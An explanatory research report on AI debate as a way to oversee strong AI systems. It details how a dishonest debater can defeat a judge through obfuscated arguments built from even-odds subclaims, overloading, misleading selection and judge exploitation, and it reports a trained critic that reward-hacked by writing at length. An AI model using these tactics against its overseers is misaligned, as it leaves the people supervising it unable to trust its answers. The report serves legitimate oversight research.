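# Obfuscated and misleading arguments as the skill that defeats AI debate

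## How AI debate works and what a dishonest debater must do to win

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who cannot reliably answer it alone picks the winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Supporters hope that the side defending the correct answer will usually win, so training AI systems on these debates will make them truthful.

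Debate is a method of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to keep supervision accurate as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF teaches the model to sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Debate adds an opponent that is rewarded for exposing flaws. A debater can still win with a wrong answer if it can keep the judge from seeing the flaw in its case or from counting that flaw against it.

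### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, described the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. A model learns it by self-play, competing against copies of itself, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go.

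The running example in "AI safety via debate" is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska. The other says Bali is better because it is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument down to a point that the traveller can check, whereas a full comparison would also cover beaches, seasons and every other destination. A debater that switches to Hawaii halfway through concedes and loses.

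The method depends on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. Where it holds, they hope that the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In their version of the game, neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, so that one system always defends a wrong answer. The terms "honest debater" and "dishonest debater" therefore refer to the side a system defends, whatever it believes.

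### What a limited judge can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In their analysis, a simple program that must finish quickly replaces the human judge. Alone, this program can solve only fairly easy problems. If one AI system gives it a solution to check, it can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. Each further round of claim and counterclaim extends the range of problems it can handle. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation runs.

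Suppose two AIs debate how many prime numbers there are up to about a billion, and the judge can add, subtract and test one number at a time. The first debater states the count for the whole range and for its lower half. If the total is false, either the stated count for the lower half or the implied count for the upper half is also false, and the opponent names the false one. The debaters then repeat this on the named half. After about thirty halvings, a single number is left, and the judge tests it.

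*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate in which one side writes out every step of a computation and the other points to one alleged error. For a computation of *s* elementary steps, the judge has to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits of the transcript, which is 23 bits for about a million steps.

These proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and many of debate's problems come from that assumption. In the prime-counting game, the opponent must be able to count the primes itself to know which half contains the false figure. A real model that suspects a lie but cannot locate it cannot say which half is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call the assumption too strong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) had already relaxed it with rules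 under which the honest side needs little more computation than solving the problem takes. Irving and colleagues had offered the mathematics only as an analogy.

### Consultancy, and the gap between debaters and judge

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison to test whether having an opponent in debate helps. In consultancy, a single AI system or human expert argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one unreliable expert faces one person who cannot check its claims.

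Debate can outperform consultancy and still not be very useful. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) consider consultancy a weak baseline because half of the consultants argue for a falsehood by design. They also tested a judge with no help and an "open" consultancy, in which the consultant chose its own answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise doesn't force consultants to argue for false answers, which makes the comparison cleaner. Still, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of a consultancy judge.

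Experimenters must also make the debaters stronger than the judge, which they do in two ways. One is an information gap, where the debaters see something the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues showed their debaters an image of a handwritten digit and had them reveal six pixels, one at a time, to an image classifier that never saw the rest. The liar could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of debates. Michael and colleagues instead used short stories averaging about 27,700 characters, from which the two debaters together could quote at most about 1.8% per round.

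In a reasoning gap, everyone sees the same material, but the debaters reason about it better. Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 on mathematics, logic and science questions with no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological topics before lay people and weaker models.

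Hiding a text from the judge and using a weaker model as the judge are both imperfect stand-ins for people supervising something much cleverer than themselves. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) note in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that hiding a text leaves the judge's reasoning intact, while the future gap between people and AI will probably include reasoning and persuasiveness as well. A weak model, by contrast, may follow arguments too poorly for its verdicts to mean much. The choice of gap also limits which kinds of deceit an experiment can reveal. If the judge sees verified quotations from a hidden story, much of a dishonest debater's power to mislead comes from choosing what to quote. A reasoning gap is better suited to studying long derivations with a buried mistake.

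### Training and one-off checks

Debate can serve as a training method or as a one-off check. In training, the judge's verdict becomes the reward that shapes the model, which can afterwards answer questions without debating. In a one-off check, models that are already trained debate a particular answer and are not updated. Most experiments, including those of Carro and colleagues, are one-off checks. Kenton and colleagues described their own 2024 tests as a proxy, because the theory predicts accurate verdicts only when the debaters have finished learning the game.

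A debater in a one-off check uses whatever skill it already has, dishonest or not, but training strengthens any habit that wins, including unintended ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, saw this in preliminary runs at Google DeepMind. They trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both as a proposer that solved a mathematics problem and as a critic that argued against the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. The proposer's reward was its share of the votes, *r*, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. Without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but left the critic less room to explain itself.

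Irving and colleagues had worried about a different failure of training. Two debaters might both become honest and then, with no lies to practice on, get worse at exposing them. A version that went back to lying could then beat them for a while.

### Three steps to defeat a lie, and four ways to stop them

To defeat a lie, the opponent must first find the error and then show it to the judge within the words and turns allowed. Finally, the judge must give the correction its proper weight. This three-step division is this report's own, not an established scheme.

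In an invented example, a town council wants to know whether an old iron bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries, and the correct answer is no. The judge is a councillor with no engineering training, and each debater has three turns of 200 words. The dishonest debater says that the bridge passed a load test in 2019. The honest debater replies that the test used a 20-tonne lorry and quotes the line of the test report that gives the weight. The councillor reads the line, sees that the test doesn't show that the bridge can carry 40 tonnes, and votes for the honest debater.

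Suppose the dishonest debater relies instead on a calculation of the forces at each of the bridge's 3,000 joints, which yields a comfortable safety margin. The honest debater's own estimate is far lower, so it is sure that some figure is wrong, but neither debater can work out which one. The honest debater can only protest that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound calculation. This is an obfuscated argument, meaning an argument for a wrong answer with an error that neither debater can feasibly locate, and it defeats the first step. Researchers became aware of such arguments through experiments with human debaters in 2020.

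Overloading disrupts the second step but not the first. Suppose the dishonest debater gives fifteen one-line reasons in one turn. The honest debater knows what is wrong with all of them, but each correction takes sixty words, so it can answer only three per turn while new reasons keep arriving. Irving and colleagues foresaw something like this and proposed that exposing one flawed point should be enough to win, unlike in competitive debating between people, where debaters lose points for leaving an argument unanswered. They conceded that human judges might find this rule unintuitive, and they thought it harder to apply when a case adds up many pieces of weak evidence.

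The second step can fail even when the dishonest debater is brief. It might say that the bridge carried a 40-tonne crane in 1998, that inspectors passed it last year, and that a bridge of the same design upstream carries such lorries daily. All of this is true, but it leaves out that the bridge has corroded since 1998, that the inspectors looked only at the road surface, and that the other bridge was reinforced with steel. With misleading selection like this, the honest debater has no false sentence to point to, so it must supply the missing background and explain why it matters within the same 200-word limit.

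Judge exploitation defeats the last step, the judge's decision. The honest debater finds the error about the load test and explains it clearly. The councillor understands but still votes the other way, because the dishonest case was longer and sounded more confident. Carro and colleagues use the term "judge hacking" for AI systems learning to exploit such biases. OpenAI's 2018 web post *AI safety via debate*, which accompanied the paper of the same name, listed among the method's limits that people might be poor judges who believe whatever they want to believe. Noticing a bias may not help judges much. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges alluded to a bias in the debate in 13 of their written explanations, and in 8 of those cases they still sided with the debater using it, though 13 cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

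Real debates mix these methods. A very long statement, for example, can give the judge too much to check and also exploit a preference for length. One way to tell the methods apart is by what would have helped the honest side. With more computing power, it might have found the wrong joint in the bridge calculation. With more words and more of the councillor's time, it could have answered the fifteen reasons. Neither would help with a councillor who understands the correction but discounts it.

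### Why general intelligence is the wrong measure

Misleading a judge can take different skills, and a model can be strong at one and weak at another. Flooding the judge with reasons takes little more than fluency, while choosing true facts that mislead takes a good sense of what the judge will infer from them. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 won by writing at length, which did not require it to get better at mathematics.

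Honest debating also takes more than one ability. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) separately measured how good a model's answers are, how well it can pick out the better ones, and how well its written critiques can do so. A model might detect that an answer is wrong but fail to explain why, which doesn't help a judge. In 2023, Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, might not have reached human level at deception or argument, even though it did well on professional exams. They allowed that better prompting could have improved its performance.

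Debate reaches its breaking point when a debater is so good at one particular skill, relative to its opponent and its judge, that debate stops favouring the correct answer. A general capability score will not show where that point is. The problem remains even when the debaters are equally strong, a condition that Irving and colleagues considered necessary and that self-play provides. Two copies of one model have the same abilities but face different tasks, and writing down 3,000 figures with a mistake among them may be far easier than finding the mistake.

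## Arguments whose error the opponent cannot find

A small team at OpenAI found obfuscated arguments while running debates in which people played the AI systems. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes these debates, which took place in the second half of 2019. *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, describes the one problem they could not fix by changing the rules.

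### Physics debates between people

Two people who understood a physics problem debated it in front of a judge who did not, with one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little calculation. One asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team looked for questions that debaters reliably got right, that attentive judges often got wrong, and that no single argument could settle. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos show what a slinky does but none of the debaters could explain why.

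At first the debaters wrote free text, up to 350 characters at a time, for judges from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These judges tended to rush. The team then found clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. After that, the team stopped looking for small statistical improvements over a baseline, because they thought honesty needed a clear and systematic advantage. They wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

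The team spent much of its time changing the rules whenever the dishonest debater found a way around them. In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer the discussion away from its weak points, so the team divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters supported their answers with two to four short claims and objected to each other's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate.

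The dishonest debater then exploited ambiguity. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air bubble, and the debater used whichever meaning suited the point under attack. The team responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent as it was when it made a statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its meaning to suit later arguments. People can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes, such as a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

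In 2020 the team also became more selective about judges. Barnes and Christiano accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that judges would be attentive but still find the physics hard. *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, an August 2020 call for volunteers, invited outsiders to attack the rules and offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters.

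The new rules seemed to deal with evasion and ambiguity, but one dishonest tactic still worked. Barnes had come across it while playing both sides of a debate about whether two pipes would squirt water equally far. She was confident that they would if there was no friction, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue the opposite from the Bernoulli principle, according to which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply higher pressure in one of the pipes, which should push the water further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the flaw, even though she had come up with it herself.

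She could have asked the judge to prefer the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on that, because they expected judges to be bad at weighing two large arguments in a field they don't understand. They wanted each debate to come down to one very small claim.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

Barnes and Christiano describe the conditions under which a debater cannot find the error in an opponent's argument. The argument is large, and a few flawed steps are enough to make it invalid. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are flawed, and going through the argument in any simple way is unlikely to find one. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

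An honest argument can also be long and conjunctive, meaning that it fails if any one of its many steps fails. Even when both debaters know that the conclusion is right, the dishonest debater can claim that one of the steps is wrong and that it can't tell which.

The judge sees almost the same debate whether the complicated argument is sound or obfuscated. One debater thinks a flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument, and the other thinks a flaw is too likely. A step the judge checks is always correct in the sound argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

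Changing the burden of proof doesn't solve this. A judge who accepts every argument in which the opponent can't show an error will accept obfuscated ones. A judge who rejects an argument whenever the opponent claims it has a flaw, but can't show it, lets the dishonest side defeat any long, sound argument. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes wrote that she had never claimed a judge couldn't keep falsehoods out, since the judge can ignore everything that might be obfuscated. The hard part is keeping the honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones.

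### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two very large primes. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but a quick test can show that the number isn't prime.

The debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 breaks down into prime factors. The honest debater says that it does, cites a primality test, and proves the test reliable in two steps, showing that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test always identifies such numbers correctly. The dishonest debater says that there are no factors. It picks a number X and makes two claims, that no prime factor is smaller than X and that none is larger. It chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is equally likely to be smaller or larger than X.

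The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, because its own test shows that factors exist, but it doesn't know which. If it could reliably tell which claim is false for any X, it could find a factor by repeated halving in about a thousand steps, which would solve a problem too hard for both debaters. The dishonest debater can likewise say that one of the two steps in the honest proof must be wrong, but that it can't tell which.

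Splitting the false claim further makes it harder to refute. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a version in which the dishonest side divides the range of possible factors into many intervals and claims that each contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the opponent has to check every interval to find them.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work in a real debate, because the two arguments look too different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence for the proof, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would be no evidence that none exists. Barnes said on Filan's podcast (2021) that such a proof wouldn't be very long. A judge could also learn to reject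 any argument that forces the opponent to solve a famously hard problem. Barnes and Christiano thought their physics arguments had no such giveaway, and they noted that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

### Building an argument from even odds

The general method does not require cryptography. The debater starts with the answer it has to defend, whether true or false, and picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help support the answer. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of those claims by the same method.

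Barnes and Christiano work through a version in formal logic. Let F be the false answer and A any statement with an even chance of being true. The dishonest debater makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because formal logic counts any implication from a false statement as true. If A is true, the second claim is false, because it leads from a true statement to a false one. So exactly one of the claims is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can only guess which.

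The debater next splits each claim in two. To defend A, it picks a new statement B, which is also equally likely to be true or false, and claims "if B, then A" and "if that conditional is true, then A". It splits the second original claim in the same way with a statement C. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, still with only one false, and each looks more than 99.9% likely to be true.

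The even odds matter because an opponent that can guess which branch contains the error has a better chance of reaching it. But its guesses have to be very accurate. An opponent that picks the right branch 60% of the time, independently at each of ten levels, reaches the false claim in only 0.6% of debates. At 75% per level it succeeds in about 6% of debates, and at 90% in about 35%. Even at 99%, it misses the error in almost one debate in ten.

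### What random checks can catch

If the honest debater has no idea where the error is, the judge might as well check steps at random. If an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them flawed, and the judge has time to check 20, the chance of finding the flaw is 2%. With 20 flawed steps, the chance of finding at least one rises to about a third. To raise that chance to 90%, the judge would have to check 900 steps if one is flawed and about 110 if 20 are.

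Passing such a check is weak evidence that an argument is sound. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to have no flaw or exactly one, finding 20 correct steps should raise its confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to only about 50.5%.

Debate was supposed to make random checking unnecessary, because the honest debater would lead the judge to the mistake. In a binary tree ten levels deep with one bad leaf, a debater that knows where the leaf is can reach it in ten choices, while one that guesses at each branch reaches it on average once in 1,024 tries. In the prime-counting game, which has about thirty halvings, guessing would succeed about once in a billion tries.

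A dishonest debater can also spread a large error so thinly that most of its detailed claims are true. Barnes and colleagues imagine debaters who can count exactly over short ranges but can only roughly estimate longer ones, although both know the total for the whole range. Say the dishonest debater claims a total that is 16 too high. It raises its estimates for the two halves equally until they add up to the false total, which makes each half about 8 too high. The honest debater also has only estimates, so it can't tell which half is further off and picks one at random. Further splits leave an excess of about 4, then 2, then 1. If the estimates are good, only about 16 of the 1,024 pieces left after ten splits contain an error, so when the debaters reach a piece they can count exactly, the dishonest debater's figure for it is probably correct.

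### Why the dishonest debater can be ignorant too

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where its own error is. In some ways this makes obfuscation easier than an outright lie. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the debater, so if the debater knows a statement is false, the opponent probably knows too. An obfuscated argument depends on neither debater knowing which step is wrong. If the dishonest debater found the wrong step, an equally capable opponent could probably find it too.

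Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a program whose author has put all the logic into one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where they are, and the author probably can't either. Writing code like that takes no special cunning.

Obfuscation still takes some skill. The debater must find relevant, ordinary-sounding subclaims and tell which ones its opponent will be unsure about. Barnes told Filan that people could probably become good at producing such arguments with practice. A reply under *Debate update* suggested that the strategy might suit AI models even if people aren't naturally good at it.

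Making both debaters more knowledgeable wouldn't necessarily help the honest side. Both might see through arguments that would have fooled them before, but the dishonest one could move on to subclaims at the edge of what they now know. The honest side's ability to locate errors has to improve faster than its opponent's ability to build arguments around what both are unsure of. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspect that debaters would drift towards obfuscation in some settings. The 2020 experiments can't show what training would do to a model, because their debaters were people.

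### Which arguments a judge can still trust

The PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The team's own extension of it, which used cross-examination to reach an even larger class of problems, makes the same assumption. Barnes and Christiano never expected to have such debaters, but they had hoped that an AI model would have shortcuts through an argument too large to write out, and could show the judge only the parts that mattered. By the end of 2020 they thought this hope was too optimistic.

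They now concluded that if the debaters can solve only problems that a computer can solve in a practical amount of time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who is all-powerful but untrustworthy, provides a single written proof. Arthur, who has limited time but can make random choices, checks it. The proof must be short enough for Arthur to handle, so the judge again cannot evaluate the vast arguments that debate was meant to make accessible.

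In practice, this leaves arguments small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, and robust arguments, whose conclusions hold unless many steps are wrong. For example, an argument might have 1,000 steps and a conclusion that holds unless at least 200 of them are flawed. If the conclusion is wrong, checking 20 steps at random will find at least one flaw about 99% of the time.

Such arguments can still be far too long for an unaided person to follow, so debate would remain useful. In the discussion under *Debate update*, a reader proposed that both debaters write out their whole case in language the judge understands, then quote from each other's case. The reply was that this works only when the case is short enough to write down.

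Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither small nor robust enough. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to prove it to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. The expert thinks in concepts that make the argument short, and trusts those concepts partly from experience. The argument becomes long and unfamiliar when it is spelled out for a layperson, and the expert may no longer spot a mistake in it.

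### Can the honest side show the difference?

Barnes and Christiano point out that honest debaters often can't present their real reasoning, so a judge may not be able to spot an obfuscated argument by noticing that nobody would actually have reached the conclusion that way. Honest debaters who relied on intuitions or shortcuts that the judge doesn't share must justify these or lay out the whole argument without them.

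Honest arguments might also be recognisably more robust. To test this, Barnes and Christiano compared their obfuscated arguments with two partly written honest ones. The honest ones already had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument filled in. In the final claims of one of them, the two sides' estimates never differed by more than about 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. Such small differences can matter a great deal, because if each of 30 steps has an independent 96% chance of being right, the chance that all 30 are right is only 29%.

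The honest arguments in Barnes's experiments were fragile too, though better debaters might have found more robust ones. Barnes conceded in 2025 that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought it was easy to find cases where a debater knows something but has no compact and robust argument for it, although such cases might be rare. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since designed debate rules that favour robust arguments, but they acknowledge that these rules can't separate true arguments from false ones when both are fragile.

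The honest side might instead persuade the judge that the opponent would have found a real flaw if there were one, as with the primality proof. Barnes and Christiano accept that this would defeat the trick, so they make its failure one of their conditions for the trick to work. It fails if a flaw could have gone unnoticed, if the honest debater doesn't know whether one could have, or if the debater knows only from long experience that it can't pass on. Barnes gave Filan an example from mechanics, where an argument about forces might look suspicious to her because arguments about energy are generally simpler. She would struggle to prove this to a judge who hadn't solved many such problems, and in quantum physics she would have no such feeling. In 2025 she still hoped for a future protocol that could recognise when debaters would be able to find a flaw.

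A debater may also be unable to build these arguments for every claim, because it has to spread the error over many steps without making any of them look suspicious. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that this is easy with prime factors but may often be hard elsewhere, because a made-up story could soon contradict itself. Barnes wrote in 2025 that her method for building such arguments might well fail for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

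The 2020 evidence consists of worked examples, which aren't enough to settle this. Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They also saw the tactic in free-text debates, but the dishonest debater had so many easier tricks that Barnes and Christiano couldn't tell how much obfuscation helped.

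Barnes's team did not measure how often such arguments win. Barnes told Filan that the team had made up a number of them and "eyeballed them", and that it hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that the method works. A reader of *Debate update* asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told "Not systematically", so an equally good physicist might have found some of the flaws. Some later studies with human judges did not encounter obfuscation, but Irving argued in 2025, in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, that experiments since the original work had been too underpowered to detect it.

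## Debate rules designed to make hidden errors unprofitable

Obfuscation works under the older debate rules because an honest opponent must identify the false step but can't. Theorists have since changed the rules to give the honest debater a manageable task, which also changes the skills a dishonest debater needs.

### Writing the whole argument down

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposes a debate in which one debater writes out every step of its case. The opponent points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The debate is "doubly efficient" because neither the honest debater nor the judge needs an unrealistic amount of computing. If the solution takes *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*. For a million steps, that is about 20 times the work of solving the problem, ignoring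 constant factors. The number of questions for human judges stays the same however long the solution is.

The honest opponent can keep up because every step is written out and small enough to judge by itself, so it only has to read and check, not search. A debater who denied that RSA-2048 has prime factors would have to write out a test of every candidate factor, which no computer could finish.

Some steps require human judgment rather than calculation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras imagine a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, where studies with clear methodological flaws must be excluded. The first debater predicts how people would vote on each study, for instance that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw. If the opponent disputes this, the judge polls raters, and the first debater wins if the result is close enough to 75%. Small errors in these predictions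 can add up over a long computation, so the proof also requires that the final answer not change much when every prediction is slightly off.

These rules cover any problem whose complete written solution a person could check, given enough patience. But the debater must be able to write that solution, which demands a lot. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that has written some software and would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. Debate was originally meant to avoid this by following only one branch of an argument too large to write out, but a debater can hide errors in the branches that nobody writes out.

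### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in July 2026, keeps the branching but no longer asks the opponent to find the flaw. A prover defends an answer. An estimator says how likely the prover's claims are to be true, and the prover bets against these estimates. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that "yes" is correct.
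2. The prover bets that this estimate is too high or too low, or accepts it. It then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, both singly and in combination.
4. These probabilities imply a new figure for the claim the prover has just split. If the new figure is higher than the earlier estimate, a bet on "too low" wins the difference and a bet on "too high" loses it.
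5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim as the claim.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim, and this verdict settles the last bet.

The estimator loses whatever the prover wins. The stakes rise each round, so a player caught late loses more than it could have won on earlier bets. The prover also gets a small opening payment, which increases with the probability the estimator assigns to the prover's answer.

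Suppose a prover claims that a program works because all ten of its modules work. Both debaters know from a failed test that exactly one module is faulty, but neither knows which. Under the older rules, the opponent would have to name the faulty module and would be right one time in ten.

The estimator can instead give the program a 0% chance of working and each module a 90% chance. The prover picks module 4 and bets that 90% is too low. For simplicity, suppose a person then inspects the module. Nine times out of ten it works and the prover wins 0.1, and one time in ten it is faulty and the prover loses 0.9. The prover's average winnings are 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. A bet on "too high" also averages zero, so the prover can't gain on average from the estimator not knowing where the fault is.

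The estimator still has to combine its estimates for the modules correctly. If it treated the modules as independent, its figures would imply a 35% chance that all ten work, contradicting its opening estimate of 0%. A prover that had bet "too low" on the opening estimate would win 0.35 on average. To avoid this, the estimator must specify that exactly one module is faulty and that each is equally likely to be the faulty one.

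### What a dishonest prover now needs to know

Obfuscation relies on neither debater knowing where the error is. Under the new rules, a prover profits only if it knows something about the error that the estimator doesn't. If it knew that module 4 worked, it could bet "too low" and win 0.1 every time, or if it knew that module 7 was faulty, it could bet "too high" and win 0.9.

The protocol therefore depends on the estimator knowing what the prover knows. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked what happens if only the prover knows where the flaw is. Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that the estimator could also see the prover's thoughts or context. He accepted that a stronger or very different prover could use arguments that the estimator can't defend against. Copies of a single model come closest to having the same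 knowledge, at least at the start of training.

A prover can also profit by exploiting predictable human errors. A second reader imagined human judges who always rate gloomy claims as improbable. The prover could write subclaims that trigger this habit, forcing the estimator to either disagree with the judges or contradict itself. Irving called systematic human error a big issue. The protocol does not remove it, because the last bet depends on a human verdict.

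### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one guarantee against dishonest provers and another for honest ones. In the formulas below, *d* is the number of times the argument splits, *q* is the number of subclaims per split, and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims.

Against any prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average winnings to *p*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *p* is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, *d* is the number of splits, and η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by computing more. An honest prover with a suitable argument can secure at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on nearly all questions, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the honest prover earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039, while a prover that is right on 70% of questions earns at most about 0.0027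 plus η. These bounds guarantee that the honest prover earns more only if η is less than about 0.0012.

This precision requires a lot of computation. The estimator's computation grows with 1/η², so a margin of 0.001 multiplies it by a million. It also grows with 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Even the ten-module program would be hard to fit within the proof's bound on computation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that *q* is a small fixed number.

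The proof that a good estimator exists starts with one that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. Whenever the prover could tell the estimates from the truth on average, the proof adjusts them towards the truth. After a limited number of adjustments, the prover can no longer detect a difference. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because finding the true answers needed for each adjustment would take exponential computing power. The proof shows that a modest-sized estimator exists but gives no practical way to build it, so training would have to find one.

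The guarantees combine if the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator then finds its best reply, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. A prover that maximises its reward under these conditions answers almost all questions correctly. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a single debate can still reward the wrong side.

### Which arguments are stable enough

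An honest prover can count on its reward only if it can correctly answer every subclaim it might raise and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, no matter how the errors coincide.

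Suppose three inspectors approve a bridge, and each report has at most a 10% chance of being wrong. If the conclusion needs only two correct reports, its chance of being wrong is at most 15%, so ρ is 1.5. If it needs all three, the chance can reach 30%, so ρ is 3. In the ten-module program, each subclaim had only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion was certainly wrong, so ρ is 10.

Stability matters because the estimator can be dishonest too. Suppose the ten-module program works and the prover correctly says so. A dishonest estimator can give the same figures as before, 0% for the program and 90% for each module, which are consistent if exactly one module is faulty. The figure for the program is completely wrong, but each module's figure is off by only 0.1, so the honest prover can win only 0.1 by betting on a module. In the example with three inspectors, where the conclusion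 needs only two of them, the estimator would have to be wrong by at least two thirds about one of the reports to make 0% look consistent, and the prover could bet on that report.

The estimates for the ten modules are identical whether the program is sound or faulty, so the protocol can't distinguish a true argument from a false one when both are unstable. The honest prover then can't count on a reward, but the limit on a dishonest prover's winnings still holds. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety.

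The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the earlier ones, and this led to an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined as co-authors for the revision, found and fixed the error.

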